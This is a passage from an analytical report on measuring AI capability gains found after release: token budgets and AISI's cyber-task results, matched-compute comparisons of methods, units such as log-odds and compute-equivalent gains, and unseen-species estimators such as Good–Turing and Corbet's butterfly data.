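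The curve can't fall, because a correct answer keeps its credit even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores were lower on most benchmarks. METR (2026) points out that a model may work differently if it is told its budget is small. A long run stopped early may therefore differ from a short run, though nobody knows by how much.

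### Ways to use more tokens

The simplest way to spend more computation is to let one attempt run longer. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the smallest limit among the models in AISI's study was 200,000 tokens. So whenever the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier turns with its own summary and continued.

McFadyen and colleagues also let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts they told it whether each answer was right, and in the other half they told it only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The 25-point gain is relevant only to someone who can check the model's answers, for example by testing whether an exploit works.

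Another option is to split the budget among fresh attempts. With 5 million tokens per question, one long attempt solved 41.7% of the exam questions, while at least one of ten short attempts succeeded on 60.6%. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ten short attempts did better than one long one only when the total budget was above roughly 5 million tokens. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues suggest this is because the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from run to run, so if a task takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million will all fail.

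*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving, but at the largest budgets, continuing a single attempt improved results more slowly than starting again and keeping the best result would have.

### What AISI found

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported on hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* raised the budget to 50 million tokens, and models solved 8% of AISI's tasks only with more than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. An average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not say how much of the effect came from the scaffold.

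The June study by McFadyen and colleagues covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every test. Six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took the five tests outside cybersecurity. The table gives the average gain between the largest budget that other testers typically use and AISI's own cap:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | AISI's cap | Gain, points |
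|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their typical budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. That is probably a relative increase, since the 22% it reports for Humanity's Last Exam is larger than the total gain of 11.9 points in the table. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because AISI used only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by about 8 points.

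The July results also show that measured time horizons depend on the token budget. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do but keeps the 80% horizons measurable. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

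For models released over the past year, AISI found that the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. This is good evidence that the measured pace depends on the budget, but the 60% figure is uncertain because the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the suite's 12-hour maximum, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The choice of models affects the measured pace at least as much as the budget does. In February, AISI had estimated with the same 2.5-million-token cap that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, since late 2024.

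### Why HealthBench levelled off

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving noticeably within the typical 16,000 tokens. They rarely went on to use millions of tokens, because AISI ended an attempt once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. At least 99.5% of HealthBench attempts ended that way.

Fresh attempts did help, since one long attempt reached the study's pass mark about 50% of the time, while at least one of ten short attempts did so 78% of the time. The flat curve therefore shows that the models gained little from continuing the same attempt, and their best answer across several attempts may be considerably better. A user would still need a way to pick out that answer. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues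 add that the models may lack the medical knowledge, or that the scaffold or the automatic grader may be at fault.

### A discovery or a purchase?

A gain from a larger computation budget is an elicitation gain, since the checkpoint stays the same. It is also a discovery only if people could not already have predicted it. If a developer publishes a curve that rises by 5 points with every doubling of computation, a customer who pays for one more doubling and gets 5 more points has not made a discovery, because the gain could be predicted from the curve.

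The March results were closer to a discovery. AISI explains that until about November 2025, extra budget rarely helped because models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes. Testers therefore had a reason to stop early, and the finding that the newest models could keep making progress was new. Price was not much of an obstacle, since five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model at $10 a run.

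Jorgensen and colleagues found that success rates rise smoothly with the logarithm of the budget, but that it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will unlock. Someone who expects the success rate to rise by 5 points may still be surprised to find that one of the newly solved tasks is dangerous.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also separates two reasons a model may use more tokens. The task may be larger, so that a person would need more hours too, or the model may be spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second is paying extra for performance. By this standard, much of the rise in AISI's horizons may come from giving models the tokens that longer tasks ordinarily need, which the old cap did not allow.

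Falling prices make discoveries harder to date. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability falls by a median factor of 73 a year. Much of this drop comes from switching to newer models, so running an old checkpoint won't get cheaper as fast. Still, a run that nobody would pay for at launch may become routine later, and the resulting discovery will then seem to have taken a long time even though it required no new idea.

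### Comparing methods at equal budgets

To separate method from budget, a tester needs four scores from the same checkpoint on the same tasks. The first step is to compare the old and new methods at equal budgets, and the second is to compare each method with itself at different budgets. Here is an invented example:

| | 2 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 30% | 42% |
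| New method | 38% | 60% |

The score rises by 30 points in total, from 30% to 60%. Anyone could have gained 12 of those points by giving the old method more tokens, and the other 18 required the new method. If we change the method first, we attribute 8 points to the method and 22 to the budget. The answers differ because the new method makes better use of extra tokens, as summarizing does when a model has run out of room in its context window. For identifying discoveries, it is better to change the budget first, because this credits the new method only with what the old one could not have achieved with the same budget. If the old method had scored 58% with 20 million tokens, almost all of the gain would have come from the larger budget.

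With 100 tasks and one independent attempt per cell, the difference between 8 and 18 points would have a standard error of nearly 10 points. Testers therefore need many tasks or repeated attempts, and should compare the methods task by task.

The old method should also get a fair chance to use the larger budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applies the same idea to systems in which several copies of a model exchange messages:

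*p*(new) − *p*(old) = [*p*(new) − *f*(*B*)] + [*f*(*B*) − *p*(old)].

Here *f*(*B*) is the best score that copies working without messages can reach with the new system's budget *B*. The first bracket is the effect of the method and the second is the effect of computation. Testers can't try every way of using the budget, so they will tend to underestimate *f*(*B*) and overestimate the method's effect.

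In one set of results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzes, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five copies of the model was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among five independent answers scored 74.7% and used less computation than the debate. The debate's apparent gain of 4.5 points therefore combines a gain of about 7.6 points from having more answers with a loss of about 3.1 points from debating. Across nine studies, several agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they showed no advantage over repeated sampling.

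*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) matched computation more exactly by counting every token a method generated, including its criticism of its own drafts. It compared each method with a vote among as many independent answers as the same number of tokens allowed. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. However, the models were small and the tasks were all mathematics, so the results are weak evidence about frontier agents working with tools.

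Some new methods still outperform older ones when both have the same budget. *EvoMAS* (2026) introduces a method that designs teams of agents by evolutionary search. In its experiments, running an older software agent repeatedly, with 29 million tokens instead of 2.3 million, left its score at 33.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new method kept a lead of 7.7 points at a matched budget.

Equal computation budgets can be hard to verify. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared systems at equal numbers of requested thinking tokens, because the provider's counts of the tokens actually used were unreliable.

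Extra computation probably doesn't explain the GPT-4o result on InterCode-CTF either. The final agent could take more turns in total (150 against 100) and read more text in each, but ten attempts with the old design had already shown that more attempts would hardly have helped.

### Why newer models gain more

A longer run is useful only if the model is still making progress. In a 50-million-token run, a model that makes a fatal mistake after 2 million tokens and doesn't notice will waste the other 48 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on only four. So the newer models gained more from large token budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and failed less often, and less because they used fewer tokens.

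Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in how much models gain per extra token, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their performance levelled off. These findings conflict less with AISI's results than they seem to, because Ruiloba Portilla compared different models' published scores, mostly on question-and-answer tests, while AISI followed each model through long attempts.

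An older checkpoint may level off much sooner, as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 did on FrontierMath, but testers can't assume that it will. On AISI's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. The test method may also cause an early plateau. A model that summarizes its own work poorly will lose track of what it has done, so better summaries might move the plateau.

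Testers therefore need to rerun old and new checkpoints at the same set of budgets, including large ones. A smaller test can provide a first look. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations using 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation took 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens. But the short runs can't show which hard tasks a model would solve with more tokens.

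Old published scores are often no use as a baseline. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported how they had run these public benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. Without knowing the limit, a later researcher who gets a higher score can't tell how much of the difference came from using more computation. They may also be unable to rerun the old test if the developer has withdrawn the model.

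## In what units can the size of a finding be stated?

Even if a tester has a sound baseline and raises a fixed model's score without using more tokens, how large the finding looks depends on the unit. A rise from 95% to 99% and a rise from 1% to 5% are both four percentage points, but they mean very different things to someone who wants to use the model.

### Four ways to describe one gain

GPT-4o went from solving 43 of the 85 InterCode-CTF hacking exercises to solving 79. This is a gain of 42 percentage points, or an 86% reduction in errors, from 42 unsolved exercises to 6.

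Log-odds are less familiar. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so they rose from 43/42, or about 1, to 79/6, or about 13. The natural logarithm of the odds rose by 2.55. This unit is useful because benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rising slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Log-odds turn that curve into a straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

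score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A gain in log-odds is *α* times the gain in capability. Because *α* varies between benchmarks, equal gains in log-odds on two benchmarks can correspond to different gains in capability.

To convert the InterCode scores into a time horizon, we have to assume how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. If the odds of success halve whenever a task takes a person twice as long, the horizon grows by the same factor as the odds, here about 13. If the odds fall to a quarter instead, the horizon grows only by the square root of that factor, about 3.6.

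Horizons are better compared as ratios than as differences because they vary widely. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours, a ratio of 5,400 according to Understanding AI. AISI's larger token cap added 12 hours to the frontier horizon and less than 4 hours to another model's, but it multiplied them by similar factors, 7 and 6.

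The table applies all four units to GPT-4o's gain, to GPT-4 Turbo's gain with Naptime on the buffer overflow tests, and to three invented gains. The last column assumes that the odds halve when a task doubles in length.

| Change in score | Points | Errors removed | Log-odds | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 51% to 93% | 42 | 86% | 2.55 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2% to 71% | 69 | 70% | 4.79 | 120 |
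| Invented, 50% to 70% | 20 | 40% | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Invented, 95% to 99% | 4 | 80% | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Invented, 1% to 5% | 4 | 4% | 1.65 | 5.2 |

The ranking of the two real results depends on the unit. GPT-4 Turbo gained more in points and log-odds, but GPT-4o's new agent removed a larger share of the errors. The choice of unit matters even more for the three invented gains. The rise from 50% to 70% is the largest in points but the smallest in log-odds. The two four-point gains are equal in log-odds, but one removes a share of the errors twenty times as large as the other.

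The choice of unit should depend on the consequences of failure. If a person has to redo every task the model fails, raising the success rate from 95% to 99% saves four-fifths of that work, while raising it from 1% to 5% saves almost none. But if attempts take little time or money and success is easy to check, as with a working exploit, going from 1% to 5% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to 20.

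Log-odds are sensitive to small changes in score near 0% and 100%. One exercise more or less would have changed GPT-4o's final odds from 13 to 16 or 11, and a score of 0% has no finite log-odds. We shouldn't take the ratio of 120 for GPT-4 Turbo literally, because the 2% came from a prompt that gave the model no room to work. Guessing also affects the odds, since random answers to four-option questions score 25%, as Ho and colleagues note. Going from 30% to 40% on such a test multiplies the odds by 1.6, or by 3.5 if we rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

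### Training computation as a common unit

None of these units tells us whether 7 points on a mathematics test is a bigger gain than 7 points on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed to translate both into training computation. Let *P*₀(*C*) be the score of a model that had training computation *C*, tested without the technique, and let *P*₁(*C*) be its score with the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor *c* that solves

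*P*₀(*c* × *C*) = *P*₁(*C*).

In words, a model with *c* times the training computation and no technique would match the original model with it.

Suppose every tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points and the technique adds 7. Then 10 × log₁₀ *c* = 7, so *c* = 10^0.7, or about 5. The technique adds as many points as training the model with about five times the computation.

The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on how much scores rise with compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 13 points, the same technique is equivalent to using 3.5 times as much compute. That factor rises to 10 if the tenfold increase adds 7 points, and to about 3,200 if it adds only 2. A huge compute-equivalent gain may therefore only mean that bigger models barely improve on that test.

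Elicitation findings have to be compared using task scores rather than pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Nor does it change with a better prompt or scaffold.

We can also link training computation to time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training computation, and that the time horizon is roughly e^(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes. Combining the two gives

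ratio of horizons = *c*^(0.168 × 3.69) ≈ *c*^0.62.

A fivefold compute-equivalent gain would then lengthen the horizon about 2.7 times. The slope of 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, and using each family's own slope gives between 2.0 and 3.3 times. More importantly, these formulas describe differences between models. A technique that helps with one kind of task won't necessarily lengthen the horizon on others.

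### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues used only published results. They looked for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. In each case, the larger model's training computation divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on *c*. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

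Here is one example from each of the five kinds of technique in the study:

| Kind of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training computation | Running cost, multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of question, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 |
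| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80 |
| Choosing among answers | a second model rates 100 solutions | over 26 on mathematics word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better fine-tuning data | explanations written by a larger model | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives a typical range of 5 to 30. The one-time cost was at most about 10% of the original training cost and often below 0.1%.

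These estimates tend to be too high. When a benchmark had several pairs of models to compare, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the pair with the largest gain, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does best. Some techniques also used far more computation when the model was run, which accounts for part of their gains. Others involved more training than the light fine-tuning that counts as elicitation.

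The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models were GPT-3, Google's PaLM and their contemporaries. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same idea to models trained to work through a problem before answering. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models and found that, on a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored about as well as an ordinary model trained with 9 times GPT-4o's computation would. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

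Most of those comparisons are between different checkpoints, so they aren't elicitation gains. The exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to its advantage over the previous model. If the total advantage was a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of about 3, and only the factor from longer thinking is an elicitation gain. Longer thinking also required 10 to 20 times as many output tokens.

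### Months of progress

"Five times the training computation" means little to most people, so it is tempting to convert it into time. If better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with *g* times less training computation each year, then

months of progress = 12 × log *c* / log *g*.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of *g* = 10, with an 80% chance that *g* is between 2 and 50. With *g* = 10, a fivefold gain equals about 8 months of progress (12 × 0.70). It equals 28 months if *g* is 2 and 5 months if *g* is 50.

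Other estimates of *g* vary just as widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts it at about 3, according to Epoch AI's list of estimates. Ho and colleagues found about 6, with values from 1 to 50 depending on the model family. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reached about 60 using subjective weights for capability levels. A reader objected in the LessWrong comments that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks, and the author accepted this as an important limitation.

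| Source | Yearly efficiency gain | Months for a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 11 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 8 |
| MIRI | 60 | 5 |

These are months of progress at constant training computation, but developers have also been increasing computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in computation for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves tenfold a year, the combined gain is fiftyfold, and the same technique is worth only 5 months of progress at the frontier. Anyone who states a gain in months should therefore say whether the figure assumes constant training computation.

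The conversion also assumes that *g* is the same for small and large models, which may be badly wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total efficiency gain of about a factor of 8 in small training runs. Extrapolating to the amount of computation developers used in 2023, it estimated a gain of a factor of 352 from the switch from an older design to the transformer alone. The extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude, but if it is even roughly right, no single yearly rate applies to every model.

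The amount of progress in a month also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of benchmark results rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A gain equal to six months of progress at the old pace would equal about three months at the new one.

Time horizons can be converted to months more directly, but the conversion has the same problem. One model's time horizon rose sixfold under AISI's larger token cap, which is about 2.6 doublings. That equals a year of progress at AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, but only six to eight months at the later figures of 67 to 91 days.

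### Forecasting gains that nobody has found yet

Regulators and developers want to know how much a model will gain from techniques invented after its release. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on AI regulation, suggested that regulators could add a safety buffer measured in training computation. If they expected later techniques to have the same effect as 10 times more training computation, they would apply a rule meant for the capabilities of models trained with 10^26 operations to models trained with 10^25 or more.

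The factor is hard to choose. Forecasters later tried to extend the 2023 estimates into a trend, partly to judge the risk of publishing a model's weights or having them stolen. Their rates were very rough, and they warned that much of the work was guesswork. They thought the existing data were insufficient and wanted experiments, especially on how well techniques combine. They also wanted to test dangerous capabilities directly, because average gains on ordinary tasks might be a poor guide to gains in those capabilities.

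Epoch AI lists one other yearly figure for gains after the main training run, an informal estimate of threefold in Anthropic's safety policy, for which Anthropic gave no reasoning. At that rate, two years of new techniques would be worth a factor of 9. If the true rate were 1.5 a year, they would be worth 2.3, and if it were 5, they would be worth 25, so a buffer based on such a guess could easily be several times too large or too small.

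### Why one number can mislead

Gains can depend heavily on the task. Toolformer had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement at translation. Reasoning models' gains are more general, but Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked. A compute-equivalent gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make a model resemble one trained with 20 times the compute, because extra training usually helps with many tasks at once.

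The choice of comparison models can matter as much as the task. Davidson and colleagues first used PaLM models and estimated a factor of 9 or more for step-by-step prompting on many benchmarks. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made additional computation look less useful than it was. With another company's models and mostly less mathematical tests, they got factors of 1.2 to 2. On one test, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05 even though the prompting greatly helped the larger model.

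At the other extreme, fitting a straight line to one set of mathematics results gave a gain equivalent to a training run 1.2 million times larger. The researchers called this implausible, and there may not be enough text in the world for a run of that size.

The same technique can also produce different gains in models of different sizes. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a training method whose gain is a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations and 1,000 at 10^25. Elicitation can also depend on the model. Naptime, for example, helped GPT-4 Turbo enormously but GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly at all. A figure from a small model may therefore be useless for a large one.

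Gains from several techniques do not necessarily multiply either. Suppose two techniques each add 7 points on the curve where ten times the computation adds 10. If they fix different errors, together they add 14 points, which is equivalent to 25 times the computation. If they mostly fix the same errors and together add 9 points, the gain is equivalent to only 8 times the computation. Returns were uneven for AlphaCode, an early programming model from DeepMind. Its developers added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns in general but had too little data to measure them.

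The most serious objection to using the old figures today is that developers have built many of the old techniques into their models. A reasoning model already works step by step, so multiplying its capability by the 2022 gain from step-by-step prompting would count that gain twice. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) makes a similar point about scaffolds. Developers now train models in a loop where the models plan, run code and fix mistakes, and adding hand-designed structure to a plain coding agent often made the agent worse at machine-learning tasks.

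Training probably can't absorb every scaffold, though. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned to imitate models that had a scaffold. Imitators of the same size never quite caught up, although larger ones, or ones that could reason for longer, narrowed or closed the gap. Also, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a scaffold that searches can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning cannot. Both zero and the 2023 range of 5 to 30 are therefore poor forecasts for current models.

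### Abilities with no earlier score

For some findings, the baseline is zero. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that used GPT-4 and laboratory equipment to plan and run chemical syntheses. A language model on its own can't operate the equipment however long its developers train it, so *P*₀ is zero at every scale and no value of *c* solves the equation. They suggest comparing two agents instead, which works only if an earlier agent could at least attempt the task.

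If testers did try the task earlier, their failures still limit how high the old success rate could have been. Suppose an older method failed in all ten attempts and a new one succeeds in nine of ten. The old success rate was very probably below 26% and the new one is very probably above 60%, so the gain is at least about 35 percentage points. The ratio of the odds has no upper limit, because the old rate could have been one in a million. If nobody tried the task before, there is no minimum for the gain either, and it is better to describe the ability itself.

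Reliability is the easiest part of a finding's size to measure. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in at least one of ten attempts. One success in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so reports of a first success should always include the number of attempts.

Measuring the breadth of a finding requires testing the model on new tasks. If GPT-3 can turn one description into a web page, a tester could collect fifty descriptions from people who haven't seen the original prompt, some for unfamiliar kinds of page, and report the success rate for each kind. These tests are worthwhile because a skill may be narrower than it first appears. The chess skill depended on a prompt that looked like a real game, so "can play chess" would have described the finding too broadly.

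Practical consequence is harder to quantify, but the human time that a success replaces is a reasonable start. In the same article, Anthropic estimates that an expert would need over 10 hours for a network attack that Mythos completed. If an attempt costs a hypothetical $100, succeeds one time in ten and is easy to check, each success costs $1,000 on average. This may be cheaper than hiring an expert, and for someone who can't find an expert at all, the ability matters more than the money saved. A narrow ability that works one time in ten could matter more than a broad and reliable one if it lets someone break into a hospital's network.

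## How fast does discovery slow, and how much is left to find?

Developers will want to know how many more findings to expect, as well as how large a typical one is. The discovery curve should help because it ought to flatten as findings run out, but its early part contains very little information about the rare abilities that people find last.

Suppose that people find ability *i* at a rate of *λᵢ* per unit of effort, where a unit might be a thousand hours of trying things out. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* units is e^(−*λᵢt*), so the expected number of abilities found by then is

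*D*(*t*) = Σᵢ (1 − e^(−*λᵢt*)).

An ability with a rate of 1 takes one unit of effort to find on average, and an ability with a rate of 0.001 takes a thousand. The easy ones therefore tend to come first, and the hard ones make up more and more of what is left. The table shows an invented model with 80 abilities, 20 at each of four rates:

| Effort so far | Rate 1 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.001 | Total found | New per unit of effort since the row above |
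|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 54.5 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 72.6 | 0.02 |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 20 abilities, so the total grows with the logarithm of effort, just as success rates often grow with the logarithm of the token budget. If the total found after effort *t* is *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* ln *t*, the rate of discovery is *b*/*t*, so after ten times as much effort, another hour of searching finds a tenth as many abilities.

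The logarithm appears because the example has equal numbers of abilities at every scale of difficulty. In a continuous version, the density of abilities at rate *λ* is *c*/*λ*, and the slope of the curve is

∫ (*c*/*λ*) *λ* e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *c*/*t*.

This continues until people start to run out of the rarest abilities, at around 1,000 units in the table. Someone who stopped at 100 units could hardly tell whether the rarest group existed, because removing it would lower the count at that point only from 54.5 to 52.6.

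How fast discovery slows depends on how discovery rates are distributed across abilities. If all abilities had the same rate, people would find 99% of them within five times the average waiting time. At the other extreme, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, a theory of how AI systems might discover new knowledge, analyze a tail in which the *k*-th most common item turns up in proportion to 1/*k*^*α*, with *α* above 1. The effort needed for *D* distinct discoveries then grows as *D*^*α*. With *α* = 2, twice as many discoveries take four times the effort, and a hundredfold increase in effort cuts the yield per hour to a tenth. On the logarithmic curve, the same increase cuts the yield to a hundredth.

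### Evidence for a tail of hard tasks

Repeated attempts at known problems provide a real example of a tail. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed many attempts by Pythia, a family of open-weight models, at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected for independent attempts. Averaged over the problems, failure fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. They measured this average failure as the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate once most problems are solved. The decline was slower on average because the models had a tiny chance of success per attempt on a small share of the problems.

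Using the average difficulty therefore makes a search look closer to finished than it is, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns. Suppose a model's chance of success on each attempt, *p*, varies evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of tasks, with an average of 50%. If every task had a 50% chance, ten attempts would leave one task in 1,024 unsolved. With the even spread, ten attempts would leave one in 11 unsolved, which is the integral of (1 − *p*)^10 from 0 to 1.

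According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), if the share of tasks still unsolved after *n* attempts falls as *n*^(−*α*), halving that share takes 2^(1/*α*) times as many attempts, or about ten times as many when *α* = 0.3. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which produced the mathematics data, also found that models in the same family have similarly shaped curves. A stronger model starts with a higher success rate, but needs roughly the same multiple of attempts as a weaker model in its family to get from one given success rate to another.

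In all of these studies, the researchers had the full list of tasks and could count the failures. Nobody has such a list for post-release findings, so researchers have to use the findings themselves to estimate how many are still missing.

### The chance that the next report is new

An unseen-species estimator infers how many kinds remain unobserved from how many have turned up only once or a few times. The simplest is the Good–Turing estimate, which *STADS* (2018) traces to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. If people have made *n* observations, and *n*₁ kinds have turned up exactly once, then

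chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ *n*₁/*n*.

If 200 independent reports of things a model can do include 30 abilities that appear only once, the chance that the next report describes a new ability is about 30/200, or 15%.

The reason is that any one of the 200 reports would have been new to someone who had read the other 199 if nobody else had reported the same ability, which is true of 30 of them. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reviews how accurate the estimate is. Using 199 reports in place of 200 causes an average error of at most about one percentage point here. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so with 200 it could easily be several percentage points.

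Software testers already use this in fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to see what happens. *STADS* treats each new behavior as a species, so a tester can estimate the chance that the next input will reveal another one, without knowing how many behaviors there are.

Many abilities can remain undiscovered even when the next attempt is unlikely to reveal one. Suppose a model has 1,000 undiscovered abilities, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing any given one. The next attempt has only a 0.1% chance of finding something new, but another million attempts would find about 632 of them. Avestimehr and colleagues similarly note that Good–Turing measures how repetitive one batch of output is, not how much valid knowledge remains undiscovered. A search that keeps producing the same results will therefore look nearly complete even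 if much remains to be found.

### Corbet's butterflies

To forecast more than one observation ahead, we need to know how many kinds have turned up twice, three times and so on. The classic case is that of the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years in the early 1940s trapping butterflies in Malaya. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce his counts:

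| Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a very simple formula, which adds and subtracts the counts in turn:

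118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − 22 + 20 − 19 + 20 − 15 + 12 − 14 + 6 − 12 + 6 = 75.

The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Let *λ* be the number of times Corbet would expect to trap a given species in two years. The chance that he misses it on the first trip and catches it on the second is e^(−*λ*)(1 − e^(−*λ*)). Expanding the bracket gives

e^(−*λ*)*λ* − e^(−*λ*)*λ*²/2! + e^(−*λ*)*λ*³/3! − …

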